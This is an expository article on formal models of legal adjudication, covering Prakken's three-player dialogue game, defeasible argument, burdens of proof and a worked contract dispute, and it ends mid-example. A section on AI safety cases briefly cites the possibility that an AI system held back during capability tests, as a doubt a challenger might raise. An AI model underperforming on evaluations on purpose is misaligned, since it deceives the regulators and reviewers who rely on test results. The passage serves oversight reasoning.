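# Formal models of adjudication: how a neutral decider should settle a dispute between two sides

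## What an adjudication dialogue is and how formal argumentation describes it

An adjudication dialogue is a dispute in which two parties argue before a neutral third party, who regulates the argument and then decides the dispute. A civil trial is the standard example. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law, a field that builds computational models of legal reasoning, have described such disputes as games with explicit moves and used a logic of conflicting arguments to work out which side is ahead. Economists have studied the related question of what interested parties choose to tell the person who decides. Both bodies of work also apply outside the courtroom, wherever an institution has to rule between two sides. A recent example is a regulator deciding whether an AI company has shown that its system is safe.

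*A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Henry Prakken, 2008) uses an invented dispute that borrows from Dutch civil law. A plaintiff claims 500 euros from the defendant because, he says, they had a sales contract and he delivered but she did not pay. She admits the delivery and the non-payment but disputes the contract. He produces a signed document. She denies that the signature is hers and adds that she was insane when she agreed, which she supports with what appears to be a court document. He offers a lab report to show that the court document is a forgery, but the judge refuses it because it came too late. The plaintiff then argues that even if she was insane, he could not have known, since she looked normal the whole time. The judge accepts that the signature is genuine but still finds for the defendant, because looking normal was not enough when the plaintiff could have checked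 the court's register.

The judge does things here that neither party could do. The judge tells the plaintiff to prove that the signature is authentic and later, because the court document looks official, to prove that it is a fake. The judge also excludes the lab report, closes the argument and names the winner. In the model, the plaintiff and defendant are the *adversaries* and the judge is the *adjudicator*. The adversaries argue in the *argumentation phase*, where the adjudicator only regulates. Only the adjudicator makes moves in the *decision phase* that follows.

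### Adjudication and persuasion

Most earlier models of legal dispute had either no judge or one who did little more than assign turns or declare a claim true or false. They treated a dispute as a *persuasion dialogue*, a term from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who in 1984 classified dialogues by goal. Negotiation aims at a deal, inquiry at knowledge, and persuasion at resolving a difference of opinion.

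Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, illustrates persuasion dialogue with Paul and Olga, who disagree about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga grants the airbag but points to newspaper reports of airbags that expand without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technology. Olga then switches to a different objection, that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul admits that he was wrong.

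Walton and Krabbe count the conflict as resolved only when all parties hold the same view, so Paul could have kept it open indefinitely by refusing to agree. In court, the adversaries have to convince the adjudicator but do not have to agree with each other. In the 500-euro case, the judge rules that the defendant signed, although she never admits it. Adversaries can still settle a point themselves by conceding or retracting it, but they cannot keep the dispute open forever by refusing to do so.

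### The parts of a dialogue game

Persuasion and adjudication share a skeleton, which Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader for students at Utrecht, sets out as follows:

- a topic language for statements about the subject of the dispute ("this is the defendant's signature"), with a logic that fixes what follows from what;
- a communication language, which is the set of speech acts that participants can perform: usually claiming a statement, asking why it holds, giving an argument for it, conceding it and retracting it;
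- a protocol, which fixes the legal moves at each point;
- effect rules, which fix what each move commits its speaker to;
- rules for taking turns, for ending the dialogue and for its outcome.

The protocol is a function Pr that maps each legal sequence *d* of moves made so far to the set Pr(*d*) of permitted next moves. The dialogue is over when Pr(*d*) is empty.

After *d*, each participant also has a set of commitments, which are the statements that he or she has publicly taken on. Claiming or conceding a statement adds it to the speaker's set, retracting it removes it, and asking for reasons leaves the set unchanged. Giving an argument adds at least its premises. Commitments need not match beliefs, so an accused man who knows that he is guilty can stay committed to "I am innocent" throughout a trial.

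These rules determine which moves are legal but not which are strategically wise. A party can therefore withhold damaging evidence without breaking any of them, unless the designer of the procedure adds a rule against it. Economists' models of disclosure address these strategic choices.

### Defeasible arguments, attack and defeat

The logic used in such a game has to handle *defeasible* arguments, whose premises make a conclusion plausible without guaranteeing it. Prakken and Sartor give an everyday example in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*. John and Mary are married and John lives in Amsterdam, so presumably Mary lives there too. If we then learn that Mary is working in Rome for two years, we have to withdraw the conclusion, although both premises are still true. This can't happen in deductive logic, where new information never removes a conclusion.

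An opponent can attack a defeasible argument in three places. Suppose a witness says that the victim of a killing held a knife, and someone concludes from this that the victim did.

- A *premise attack* targets something the argument starts from. The witness was in the next room and could not have seen the victim.
- A *rebuttal* is an argument for the opposite conclusion. A second witness saw that the victim's hands were empty.
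- An *undercutter* is an argument that the premises do not support the conclusion in this case. The witness is a close friend of the accused, so her word shows little. The victim may have held a knife all the same.

Against a deductive argument only the premise attack is available, since anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion.

An attack marks a conflict but does not always succeed. An argument *defeats* another if it attacks the other and is not weaker, and *strictly defeats* it if the other does not defeat it in return. If two witnesses contradict each other and seem equally reliable, or nobody knows their relative reliability, the arguments based on their testimony defeat each other. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) defines a detailed logic of this kind, in which an undercutter succeeds regardless of the two arguments' relative strength.

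Relative strength can itself be in dispute. A *priority argument* is an argument that one of two conflicting arguments is the stronger. Prakken's course reader has an example about a newspaper that wants to report on a politician's illness:

- Privacy argument: the paper may not publish, because a person's health is private, and nobody may publish private information against that person's will.
- Public-interest argument: the paper may publish, because the politician is a cabinet minister, the illness might affect the minister's work, and newspapers may publish whatever has public significance.
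- Priority argument: the privacy principle comes first here, because the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work.
- Reply to the priority argument: with officials this important, even a small likelihood is enough to justify publication.

After all conflicts are considered, an argument has one of three results. It is *justified* if it wins, *overruled* if it loses and *defensible* if the conflict stays unresolved. The results change as the dispute grows:

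| Arguments so far | Privacy | Public interest | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | justified | – | – |
| Public interest added | defensible | defensible | – |
| Priority added | justified | overruled | justified |
| Equally strong reply added | defensible | defensible | defensible |

In the last row, the priority argument and the reply to it cancel out, so privacy no longer ranks above public interest and the two are tied again.

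With four arguments one can do this by eye. For larger sets the reader uses a procedure from a framework that the computer scientist Dung published in 1995. For any set *S* of arguments, let

F(*S*) = { *A* : for every *B* that defeats *A*, some *C* in *S* defeats *B* }.

The justified arguments can be found by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. F(∅) contains exactly the arguments that have no defeaters. Applying F to that set adds the arguments that these defend, and the process repeats until nothing new appears. With finitely many arguments it always stops, and the final set contains the justified arguments. Any argument that a justified argument defeats is overruled, and the rest are defensible. If the only two arguments defeat each other, F(∅) is empty and neither is justified, which is the right result for a tie.

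The repetition is needed because a defeated argument can later be restored. Prakken and Sartor give an example from Dutch law. A person who is not a minor can make contracts, and a person under 18 is a minor unless married. The argument that a buyer is seventeen defeats the argument that he can make contracts. If someone shows that the buyer is married, that defeats the objection about his age and restores the original argument.

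Prakken and Sartor read a justified claim as one that a rational adjudicator is convinced is true, a defensible claim as one that leaves the adjudicator unconvinced either way, and an overruled claim as one that the adjudicator is convinced is false. The last reading is too strong on their own definitions, because an undercutter can defeat the only argument for a claim without giving any reason to believe the opposite. For example, if the only witness who reported a knife turns out to be unreliable, the adjudicator still doesn't know whether there was a knife.

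The procedure also takes the defeat relation as given. Information about which witness is more reliable, or which principle weighs more, has to come from outside the logic. In Prakken's model, the adjudicator supplies it in the decision phase by adding arguments. The judge in the 500-euro case uses a priority argument to prefer the plaintiff's evidence about the signature, and an undercutter to attack the step from "she looked normal" to "I could not have known".

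### Burdens and standards of proof

A court must decide a case even when a logical analysis of the arguments ends in a tie, so the law has rules about who must bring evidence and who loses if doubt remains.

The *burden of production* is the duty to offer evidence on an issue once it is in dispute. The judge put it on the plaintiff when the defendant denied that the signature was hers. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is balanced. The *tactical burden* is the pressure on whichever party would lose if the dispute ended now. It follows from the state of the argument rather than being assigned by anyone, and it moved to the defendant as soon as the plaintiff showed that the disputed signature matched three of hers. The *standard of proof* is how strong the case for a claim must be before it counts as proved. In common-law countries, the standard is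 "on the balance of probabilities" for most civil claims and "beyond reasonable doubt" for criminal guilt.

### Procedural justice

Researchers went on to model procedure as well as logic because of *procedural justice*, the idea from legal and political philosophy that the quality of a decision depends partly on how the decider reached it. Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor observe in *Argumentation in legal reasoning* that one sees burdens of proof, admissibility and the role of a neutral third party only when one looks at a dispute as a procedure.

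Thomas Gordon (1993), in *The Pleadings Game*, made one of the first attempts. He drew on the legal theorist Robert Alexy, who wanted to limit judges' discretion without making judgment mechanical. In Gordon's example, two lenders, Smith and Jones, have financed the same oil tanker. The borrower has defaulted on both loans, and the lenders dispute who gets paid first. Smith relies on a state commercial code and argues that the newer law prevails. Jones relies on a shipping statute and argues that federal law prevails over state law, even if the state law is newer. Both principles are sound, but they support opposite outcomes. Gordon's game lists the points on which the lenders still disagree and leaves them for a court to decide, rather than choosing between the principles itself.

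Another reason is that limited time and effort prevent anyone from searching through every possible argument, so a workable procedure has to end the search early in a way both sides can accept as fair. Gordon allows each party at most one response to each statement and makes the party responsible for finding the best one.

In the lecture slides *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, Prakken (1998) states the strong view that a decision is just if it comes out of a fair and effective procedure. His later article takes the milder view that content also counts. The 500-euro case shows why the difference matters. Prakken notes that the plaintiff has the winning arguments if the lab report is included, and the defendant has them if it is excluded. If the report was accurate, the plaintiff lost a case he deserved to win because of a proper ruling on a deadline. A deadline may still be worth having,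 since parties who can bring evidence at any time can delay a decision indefinitely. But whether a procedure is fair and whether it tends to reach the right answer are separate questions that need different evidence.

### Safety cases and the regulator's problem

A *safety case* sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already rely on safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems should write them too. They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm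 even if it tried, and the evidence is test results and expert consultation. The scope covers a particular form of public access and a limited allowance for later improvements to the system.

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-step process: the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a company board or a regulator acts on it. The system is presumed unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, so in legal terms the developer has the burden of persuasion.

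These steps give the developer a reviewer but not an opponent. A *challenger* is a person or body that argues against a developer's safety case. Safety engineers call a recorded doubt that could undermine part of a safety case a *defeater*. In the study of defeasible reasoning, the term goes back to the philosopher John Pollock, who classified defeaters in the 1970s. A challenger's doubts can take any of the forms of attack in the logic. Suppose the developer argues that its system cannot help anyone build a weapon because the system failed a set of test tasks. A challenger might show that the testers scored the tasks wrongly (a premise attack), that the system succeeded at similar tasks elsewhere (a rebuttal), or that it may have held back during the test, so that failure does not show inability (an undercutter).

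A regulator who hears both sides has to decide between them as a judge would, but often without a judge's rules. When a challenger raises a doubt, the regulator must decide whether the challenger has to produce evidence that the doubt is serious or the developer has to produce evidence that removes it. The regulator also needs to decide whether the developer may add new test results late in the process, and when the argument has gone on long enough. If the evidence ends up balanced, there is still the question of whether the starting assumption of danger is strong enough to keep a valuable system off the market.

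Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Formal logical and economic models show what follows from given rules and motives. Reconstructing a real court case move by move tests whether the logical model can represent what judges do. Experiments can measure how often deciders reach the right answer after hearing both sides. Procedures used in safety regulation show what institutions achieve in practice, although their success is hard to measure. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, even though most practitioners consider them effective.

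## The three-player game: two adversaries and an adjudicator

Early dialogue games for legal argument gave the adjudicator little or nothing to do. In 1994 Jaap Hage, Ronald Leenes and Arno Lodder described a model with an arbiter, but as Prakken points out, their arbiter settles whether a claim is true just by saying "true" or "false". Lodder and Herczog (1995), in *DiaLaw*, turned the underlying theory into a game for two players with no arbiter. A DiaLaw player can claim, question, accept or withdraw a statement. The game ends when both players accept the opening claim or its proponent withdraws it, so if neither gives way, the dispute remains unresolved. This fits the view in Lodder's *Dialogical Argumentation* (1998) that a statement is justified once its proponent has convinced the opponent, which people who go to court have usually already failed to do.

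The Toulmin Dialogue Game has a referee, who only manages the course of play. Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng (2000), in *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games*, based the game on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of the roles that statements play in an argument, such as the data, the rule that links the data to the claim, and the authority behind the rule. In their example, one player argues that Alice should inherit John's money because she is his next of kin. Once the other player has accepted this and the rule that next of kin inherit, the referee asks whether he wants to rebut the conclusion, and he answers that she murdered John. The referee can also give the turn to whoever opposes the current claim, and ends the game when no claims are open.

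Gordon's Pleadings Game is used to identify the issues in dispute. If none remain, one side gets a summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. Otherwise the game is a draw and the case goes to a trial, which the game does not cover. In the example of the two lenders and their oil tanker, the game ends in a draw with six issues open, including whether one lender has possession of the ship and whether a ship counts as "goods".

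*Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (Leenes, 2001) compares these three games with Dutch civil court practice. In all three games, players only have to prove statements they are committed to. But if a plaintiff claims something and the defendant merely questions it, a Dutch judge may order the defendant to prove the opposite, even though she never claimed it. None of the games can represent that order, because none has a participant with the power to give it.

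### Moves, replies and who is ahead

Prakken's 2008 model adds an adjudicator to a two-player persuasion game he published in 2005. After the opening claim, each move by an adversary replies to one earlier move by the other side, which Prakken calls its *target*. The adversaries can go back to older moves instead of answering the latest one, and they can attack the same move in several ways. A dispute is therefore both a sequence in time and a tree in which each move branches from its target.

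A reply either attacks its target or surrenders to it. In this table, φ stands for any statement and −φ for its opposite:

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ |
| why φ | an argument for φ; why −φ; a ruling that the questioner must prove −φ | retract φ |
| argue *A* | why φ, for a premise φ of *A*; a counterargument | concede a premise or the conclusion of *A* |

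The adjudicator can also attack any of these moves, and any concession or retraction, by ruling it illegal.

A party who asks *why φ* disputes φ until the other side supports it. The other side can reply *why −φ*, which asks the questioner to support −φ instead. For example, if a plaintiff says "this is your signature" and the defendant asks "why should I accept that?", the plaintiff can answer "why should anyone think it isn't?", implying that the defendant has the burden of proof.

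At any point in the dispute, each move is either *in* or *out*. A move is in if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move without replies is therefore in. The plaintiff is ahead when his opening claim is in, and the defendant is ahead when it is out.

To find the status of the opening claim, one starts at the tips of the tree and works back. Suppose the plaintiff claims *p*, the defendant asks why, and the plaintiff argues for *p* from a premise *q*. Nobody has answered the argument, so it is in. The defendant's question is therefore out, and the claim is in. If the defendant then asks why *q* holds, this new question is in, the argument is out, the first question is in again, and the claim is out. An argument with several premises needs all of them, so it is out while an attack on any one of them stands, even if the defendant has conceded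 the others.

Seven basic rules, R1 to R7, keep the game orderly. The more predictable ones require a dispute to open with a claim or an argument and players to speak only in turn. They also bar players from replying to their own moves, making the same reply to the same target twice, or attacking a point after surrendering on it.

The rule on counterarguments (R7) requires a counterargument to defeat the argument it answers, so an attack that is plainly weaker than its target is not a legal move. The exception is a priority argument that stops the other side's argument from defeating an earlier one. R7 also bars a party with the burden of persuasion on a point from repeating an argument in the same line of dispute, because an opponent who had an answer the first time will have it the second time too.

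### Rulings during the argument

The adjudicator has four moves while the adversaries are arguing. *Burden(φ, p)* gives party *p* the burden of production for φ. *Illegal m* strikes out move *m* for breaking the rules of legal procedure, for instance because its evidence is inadmissible. *Pass* ends a turn, and the adversaries can use it too. *Terminate* closes the argumentation phase, and a second *terminate* closes the case.

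The plaintiff goes first. The adjudicator takes a turn after each adversary's turn, considering first whether the moves just made were legal, then whether to assign a burden, and then whether to end the argument. If the adjudicator passes, the next turn goes to whichever party is behind.

Prakken adds seven rules for the third player:

- **R8.** Only the adjudicator can make *burden*, *illegal* and *terminate* moves. In the argumentation phase the adjudicator cannot argue, and in the decision phase the adjudicator can only argue or terminate.
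- **R9.** In the argumentation phase, each ruling answers a move from the turn that has just ended, except where R10 applies.
- **R10.** If one party has asked *why φ* and the other has replied *why −φ*, the adjudicator must either rule the second question illegal or answer one of the two questions with a *burden* move.
- **R11.** A *burden* move puts the burden of production on the party who made the move it answers.
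- **R12.** Once the adjudicator has answered a move with *illegal* or *burden*, nobody can reply to that move any more.
- **R13.** After the first *terminate* the adversaries can make no more moves. After the second, nobody can.
- **R14.** If the party who is ahead can no longer fall behind, the adjudicator can only terminate.

Rulings take effect through the same in-or-out calculation as every other move. No move can reply to a ruling, so a ruling is always in, and the move it answers is permanently out. Ruling evidence inadmissible therefore has the same effect on the tree as an unanswerable counterargument, even though the evidence may be sound.

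The *illegal* move concerns the rules of a particular legal system, such as a filing deadline, which the adjudicator enforces. A party can break one of these rules, and its move stays on the record with the ruling attached. R1 to R14, however, are meant to hold for any rational adjudication, and a party cannot break them, just as a chess player cannot move a rook diagonally.

R9 makes the adjudicator deal with problems as they come up so, for example, a judge who lets a late document through on the turn it arrives cannot exclude it later. R14 protects settlements. The plaintiff can fall permanently behind only by retracting the main claim, and the defendant only by conceding it. Once either happens, the adversaries have resolved the dispute themselves, and the adjudicator cannot reach a different result.

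The *burden* move addresses Leenes's complaint. If the defendant asks why *q* holds and the adjudicator stays silent, the plaintiff is losing at that point and has to support *q*. So by default, whoever makes a statement has to support it, as in DiaLaw. But the adjudicator can reply to the defendant's question by ruling that she must prove that *q* is false. Her question is then out, and she has to bring evidence against *q* or otherwise attack the plaintiff's argument. If the adjudicator does nothing, the plaintiff can ask "why not *q*?" and R10 then forces a decision.

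Leenes's examples show why a judge would want this power. Under the Dutch code, a party who relies on certain facts has to prove them unless a special provision or reasonableness requires otherwise. Leenes applies Dutch law to the facts of *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters fired at a bird and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The injured man could not tell whose shot it was. Under Dutch law he would only have to show that one of the two hit him, and each hunter would escape liability only by proving that his own shot was not the cause.

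In medical cases, a judge may put the burden on the doctor, because a doctor can show that treatment was careful far more easily than a patient can show that it was not. In 1987 the Dutch supreme court compromised by leaving the burden of proof with the patient but requiring the doctor to supply enough facts to support his denial, so that the patient had something to argue from. Prakken's model comes close to this ruling because it lets the adjudicator give the doctor the burden of production and leave the burden of persuasion with the patient.

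The model takes the burdens of persuasion as given. The judge sets them outside the game, between its two phases. Other logics allow argument about the burdens themselves.

### Deciding by arguing

In the decision phase, the adjudicator adds arguments to the tree rather than announcing a winner, and whoever is ahead at the second *terminate* wins. The tree must therefore support the decision, and anyone can trace which points determined it.

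Prakken lists four things that the adjudicator may need to decide about the arguments on the table:

- Is a premise that neither party disputed actually true? If not, the adjudicator argues against it.
- Would the argument be good enough if nobody had opposed it? Prakken calls this *internal validity*. If the answer is no, the adjudicator moves an undercutter.
- Is there a good counterargument that the parties missed? The adjudicator can add it.
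- Does the argument survive its competition with the arguments against it? Prakken calls this *dialectical validity*, and the adjudicator typically settles it with a priority argument.

In each case silence means acceptance, but its effect depends on the state of the tree. If two arguments are equally strong and the plaintiff has the burden of persuasion, a silent adjudicator leaves the defendant's argument standing and the plaintiff's out.

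The adjudicator, unlike the adversaries, may also reply to his or her own arguments. Prakken allows this because judges sometimes reason by debating with themselves, as in "normally this rule applies, but here there is an exception". He admits that a phase with only one speaker does not really fit a framework designed for dialogue.

This adjudicator is more powerful than the Dutch civil judge in Leenes's account. In Dutch civil procedure, the court must accept uncontested facts as true, even if the judge knows they are false. Prakken's adjudicator can attack a premise that both adversaries left unchallenged. Whether an adjudicator should have this power depends on what the procedure is for. Two private parties arguing over 500 euros can reasonably decide between themselves what to contest. That is less reasonable when the outcome affects other people, since both sides may have reasons to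 leave the same weak premise unchallenged.

### The contract dispute, move by move

In the 500-euro case, the defendant attacks the contract on two independent grounds, the signature and her insanity, and needs only one to succeed. The plaintiff has the burden of persuasion on every point. The table uses Prakken's numbering and omits the passes, as he does. P is the plaintiff, D the defendant and J the judge, and the last three columns show who is ahead after each move.

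| No. | Move | Answers | Signature | Insanity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: You owe me 500 euros. | – | – | – | P |
| 2 | D: Why? | 1 | – | – | D |
| 3 | P: We had a contract, I delivered and you did not pay. | 2 | – | – | P |
| 4, 5 | D: I concede the delivery and the non-payment. | 3 | – | – | P |
| 6 | D: Why did we have a contract? | 3 | – | – | D |
| 7 | P: We both signed this document. | 6 | – | – | P |
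| 8 | D: Why is that my signature? | 7 | D | – | D |
| 9 | P: Why is it not? | 8 | P | – | P |
| 10 | J: The plaintiff must prove that it is. | 9 | D | – | D |
| 11 | P: It looks like three other signatures of yours. | 8 | P | – | P |
| 12 | D: It does not look like this one, which is also mine. | 11 | D | – | D |
| 13 | D: Besides, I was insane, so the rule on signed documents does not apply. | 7 | D | D | D |
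| 14 | P: Why were you insane? | 13 | D | P | D |
| 15 | D: This court document declares me insane. | 14 | D | D | D |
| 16 | P: Why is that a court document? | 15 | D | P | D |
| 17 | J: The plaintiff must prove that it is not. | 16 | D | D | D |
| 18 | P: A lab report shows that it is forged. | 15 | D | P | D |
| 19 | J: The lab report is inadmissible. | 18 | D | D | D |
| 20 | P: I could not have known that you were insane. | 13 | D | P | D |
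| 21 | D: Why not? | 20 | D | D | D |
| 22 | P: You looked normal all the time. | 21 | D | P | D |
| 23 | J: The argument is closed. | – | D | P | D |
| 24 | J: The plaintiff's signature evidence is stronger. | 12 | P | P | P |
| 25 | J: Looking normal is not enough; he could have checked the register. | 22 | P | D | D |
| 26 | J: The case is closed. | – | P | D | D |

The plaintiff asks the question at move 9 to avoid having to prove anything, and this works for one turn. Since the questions at moves 8 and 9 now oppose each other, R10 requires the judge to choose between them. The judge follows the Dutch rule that whoever relies on a disputed signature must prove it is genuine, and so answers move 9. This removes that question from play and puts the plaintiff behind again. If the judge had answered move 8 instead, the defendant would have had to produce evidence that the signature was not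 hers.

At move 12 the defendant brings up a single signature that does not match. Her evidence is no better than the plaintiff's, but that is enough because a tie on the signature counts against him. This agrees with a 1992 Dutch supreme court ruling, cited by Leenes, that a defendant who brings facts only to cast doubt on the plaintiff's facts does not have to prove them. But in DiaLaw, a player who claims the opposite takes on the burden of proving it.

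If the defendant had the burden of persuasion for her claim that something is wrong with the signature, the plaintiff would win the tie. He could repeat his argument from the three matching signatures, since the ban on repetition would then apply to her. The judge would not need move 24.

Move 17 is the kind of ruling that Leenes found missing from the older games. The plaintiff has only asked a question, but Dutch law presumes that something that looks like an official document is one, so the judge orders him to prove that it isn't. R12 closes his question to further replies, and he can meet the burden only by arguing directly that the document is not genuine. The judge strikes out his argument for this, the lab report, as late, and the document stands again.

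The defendant stays ahead overall from move 12 until the end of the argument, because nobody answers her evidence about the signature. The rulings at moves 17 and 19 change only who is ahead on insanity. They become important in the decision phase, when the judge finds the plaintiff's signature evidence more convincing at move 24. This removes the defendant's first ground, so the case now depends on insanity. The plaintiff is winning for one move, until move 25 undercuts his argument on that issue, which is that he could not have known.

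If the judge had admitted the lab report, the defendant would have had no support for her claim of insanity, and the plaintiff would have won despite move 25. He would also have won if the judge had left the burden with the defendant at move 17 and she had found no further evidence that the document was real. So both procedural rulings were decisive, although neither changed who was ahead at the time.

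The judge could also have closed the case at move 24 without arguing. The defendant would still have won, but the reason would have been a tie over the signature rather than the insanity. A party who wants to know why he lost, or whether better evidence would have helped, needs to know which reason decided the case.

### Unfair hearings that the rules allow

Prakken gives two reasons for formalising a procedure. Doing so helps explain how its parts fit together, and it allows one to state the properties that make a procedure fair or effective and then test whether the procedure has them. His own game does not have all of these properties.

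The rules do not guarantee that the defendant gets to speak, because the adjudicator may terminate right after the plaintiff's opening claim. The claim then has the status *in*, since nobody has attacked it. In the decision phase, the adjudicator can only put forward arguments, and the game does not permit an argument in direct reply to a bare claim. If the adjudicator then plays a second *terminate*, the plaintiff wins without having argued for the claim. Prakken remarks only that ending a dispute after one move would not make much sense. Gordon's Pleadings Game is stricter, because each party must answer every relevant statement and the game ends only when no such statement is left.

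Less obviously, the turn-taking rule conflicts with Prakken's worked example. Under the rule, the turn goes to whoever is behind after the adjudicator passes. At move 14 the plaintiff asks for proof of the insanity, but he is still losing overall because of the signature, so the next turn should be his again. The defendant replies anyway, at move 15 and later at move 21.

She could lose a case that she had the evidence to win if the judge applied the rule strictly and then closed the argument. At move 24 she would lose the point about the signature, and the question about her insanity would still be unanswered because she had never had a turn to answer it. She could protect herself only by offering the court document at move 13, before anyone asked for it. A simple repair would be to give the turn to any party who has yet to answer an attack on one of their moves, regardless of who is ahead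 overall.

The adversaries also cannot respond to anything the adjudicator says in the decision phase, and the rules do not limit the premises the adjudicator may introduce then. The judge's decisive point is that the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, a point neither party had raised. Perhaps the register was closed to the public that week, but the plaintiff has no opportunity to say so.

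Real courts do have such limits, although they can be hard to draw. According to Leenes, a Dutch civil court may complete the parties' arguments with law and with generally known facts. In one case, a man left clippings from his yew tree within reach of a neighbour's horse, which ate them and died. The supreme court held that the danger of yew to horses is not generally known, so the man had no obligation to put the clippings elsewhere. Critics in the press replied that anyone who gardens knows of the danger. In Prakken's game, an adjudicator could have added the premise or left it out without hearing either side on whether it was common knowledge.

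The rules also do not restrain how the adjudicator weighs the evidence. The only premise of the priority argument at move 24 is that the plaintiff's evidence convinced the judge. A judge who preferred the weaker evidence could make the same move, and no one could reply. The game does make such a preference visible, because it appears in the tree as a separate move that an appeal court could examine.

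### Arguing about the rulings

Rulings in the argumentation phase include even less of the judge's reasoning. When the judge orders the plaintiff to prove that the signature is authentic, the order rests on a legal rule. The judge cites that rule in the informal version of the example, but the formal *burden* move has no place for it. The *illegal* move that excludes the lab report also omits the deadline. The adversaries cannot object once the judge has ruled.

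Prakken defends the last of these restrictions. If the parties could attack a ruling as they attack each other's arguments, the ruling would become one more contribution to the debate and would no longer settle it. Legal systems allow appeals, but in his view an appeal starts a new dialogue.

He proposes instead that the adversaries argue about a ruling before the adjudicator makes it. The moves *illegal* and *burden* would disappear. In their place, participants could put forward ordinary arguments that a move is illegal, or that a party has the burden of production for a statement, and these arguments would be open to all the usual replies. The defendant might argue that the lab report is inadmissible because it came after the deadline, and the plaintiff might answer that the deadline should not apply because he could not have ordered the report before seeing the document. The judge would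 decide between these arguments in the same way as between arguments about the signature, with an undercutter or a priority argument, and would therefore have to give a reason.

The parties would have to finish the dispute about the ruling before returning to the main one, because the ruling determines what they may argue about next. Prakken expects that each such dispute might need its own argumentation and decision phases, but he does not discuss how these disputes could multiply. For example, someone has to prove that the lab report was late, and the parties can disagree about who, which opens a further dispute with its own two phases. A party who benefits from delay would have an incentive to use every phase. Any workable version therefore needs a point at which the adjudicator can rule without hearing more, so the last level would probably still use the bare ruling of the original model.

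It also remains open whether the tree and the logic agree in the three-player game. Prakken proved that they do in the two-player game: the opening claim is in exactly when the arguments with undisputed premises make it justified. The proof requires that neither player has conceded a point, since people can concede things that logic would let them defend, and that the players have used every relevant argument they could build from the premises already stated. So under good play, the side with the better arguments wins.

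Prakken leaves it to future work to find out whether something similar holds with three players. The contract dispute shows two reasons this is harder. First, one has to remove whatever the judge excluded, such as the lab report, before comparing the tree with the logic. Second, after the ruling at move 17, the court document counts as genuine although nobody has given an argument that it is, so one has to treat a disputed premise as undisputed in the logic.

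Even such a proof would show only that the outcome matches the arguments that survived the rulings, not that the rulings were right. The model also assumes that the parties state every premise and step. People often leave parts of their arguments unstated, but Prakken sets this aside and considers it a hard problem in its own right.

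## Formal models of who has to prove what

Prakken's three-player game takes the burdens of persuasion as given, although these burdens settle every issue on which the evidence is balanced. A more basic problem was that logics of conflicting arguments could not represent a dispute in which each side has something to prove. Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist in Bologna and Florence, addressed this in a series of systems, which Sartor and other colleagues have kept revising.

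### Two burdens on one issue

Laws often consist of a rule and its exceptions. Killing someone with intent is murder, unless it was self-defence. An offer and its acceptance make a contract, unless the person who accepted was insane. Prakken and Sartor use these two rules to show how the burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different sides.

In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence of the killing and the intent. It can't be expected to anticipate every possible defence, so an accused who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it. Once he has, the prosecution must persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence, because a court may not convict while reasonable doubt remains. In a contract case, a defendant who says she was insane has to both produce evidence of it and persuade the court. If the evidence is balanced, the contract stands.

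| Issue | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and intent | prosecution | prosecution |
| Self-defence | accused | prosecution, that there was none |
| Offer and acceptance | plaintiff | plaintiff |
| Insanity | defendant | defendant |

Courts check the two burdens at different times and against different standards. The standard for the burden of production is low. In some formulations a "scintilla of evidence" is enough, and in others reasonable people must be able to disagree about the issue. In a common-law trial, the judge checks this burden first, and a party with no evidence loses the issue without the jury considering it. The burden of persuasion matters only once all the evidence is in. A party who has produced enough evidence has met the burden of production, so that burden never passes to the other side.

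The tactical burden does move back and forth. Suppose the prosecution has proved the killing and the intent. The accused would lose if the trial ended now, so he calls a witness who says the victim threatened him with a knife. Now the prosecution is in danger of losing, so it calls a witness who says the accused had time to run away. The accused answers that this witness was a friend of the victim, which puts the prosecution in danger again. The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout, which makes its tactical burden heavier, since it has to remove doubt and the accused only has to create it.

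How strong a counterargument must be therefore depends on its subject. Suppose two witnesses say that the defendant in the contract case accepted the offer. Their evidence rests on the everyday generalisation that two witnesses who agree are usually right. The defendant can defeat it by raising doubt about the witnesses, because the plaintiff has to prove acceptance. But if she claims that she was insane, she relies on an exception in the law itself, and raising doubt about her sanity is not enough.

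### Why an ordinary logic gives the wrong answer

Prakken and Sartor's first system, from 1996, which they later called the Inference System, uses a game between a *proponent* and an *opponent* to test whether an argument is justified. The game is a method of calculating from a fixed stock of information, and they do not offer it as a picture of how people argue in court. The proponent opens with the argument under test, and each player must then defeat the other's last argument. The proponent's replies must *strictly* defeat their targets, and the proponent may not repeat an argument. A player with no move left loses. An argument is justified if the proponent can win however the opponent plays, which gives the same results as applying Dung's function F repeatedly.

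The stricter requirement on the proponent represents the burden of persuasion, since a tie is enough for the opponent but not for the proponent. This suits a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to persuade the court on every issue.

It does not suit the contract case. Suppose that nobody disputes the offer and acceptance, that a doctor's statement says the defendant was insane, and that other evidence of equal weight says she was sane. The game goes as follows:

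1. The plaintiff, as proponent, argues that there is a contract because she accepted his offer.
2. The defendant argues that she was insane, relying on the doctor's statement. This defeats his argument, because it establishes an exception to his rule.
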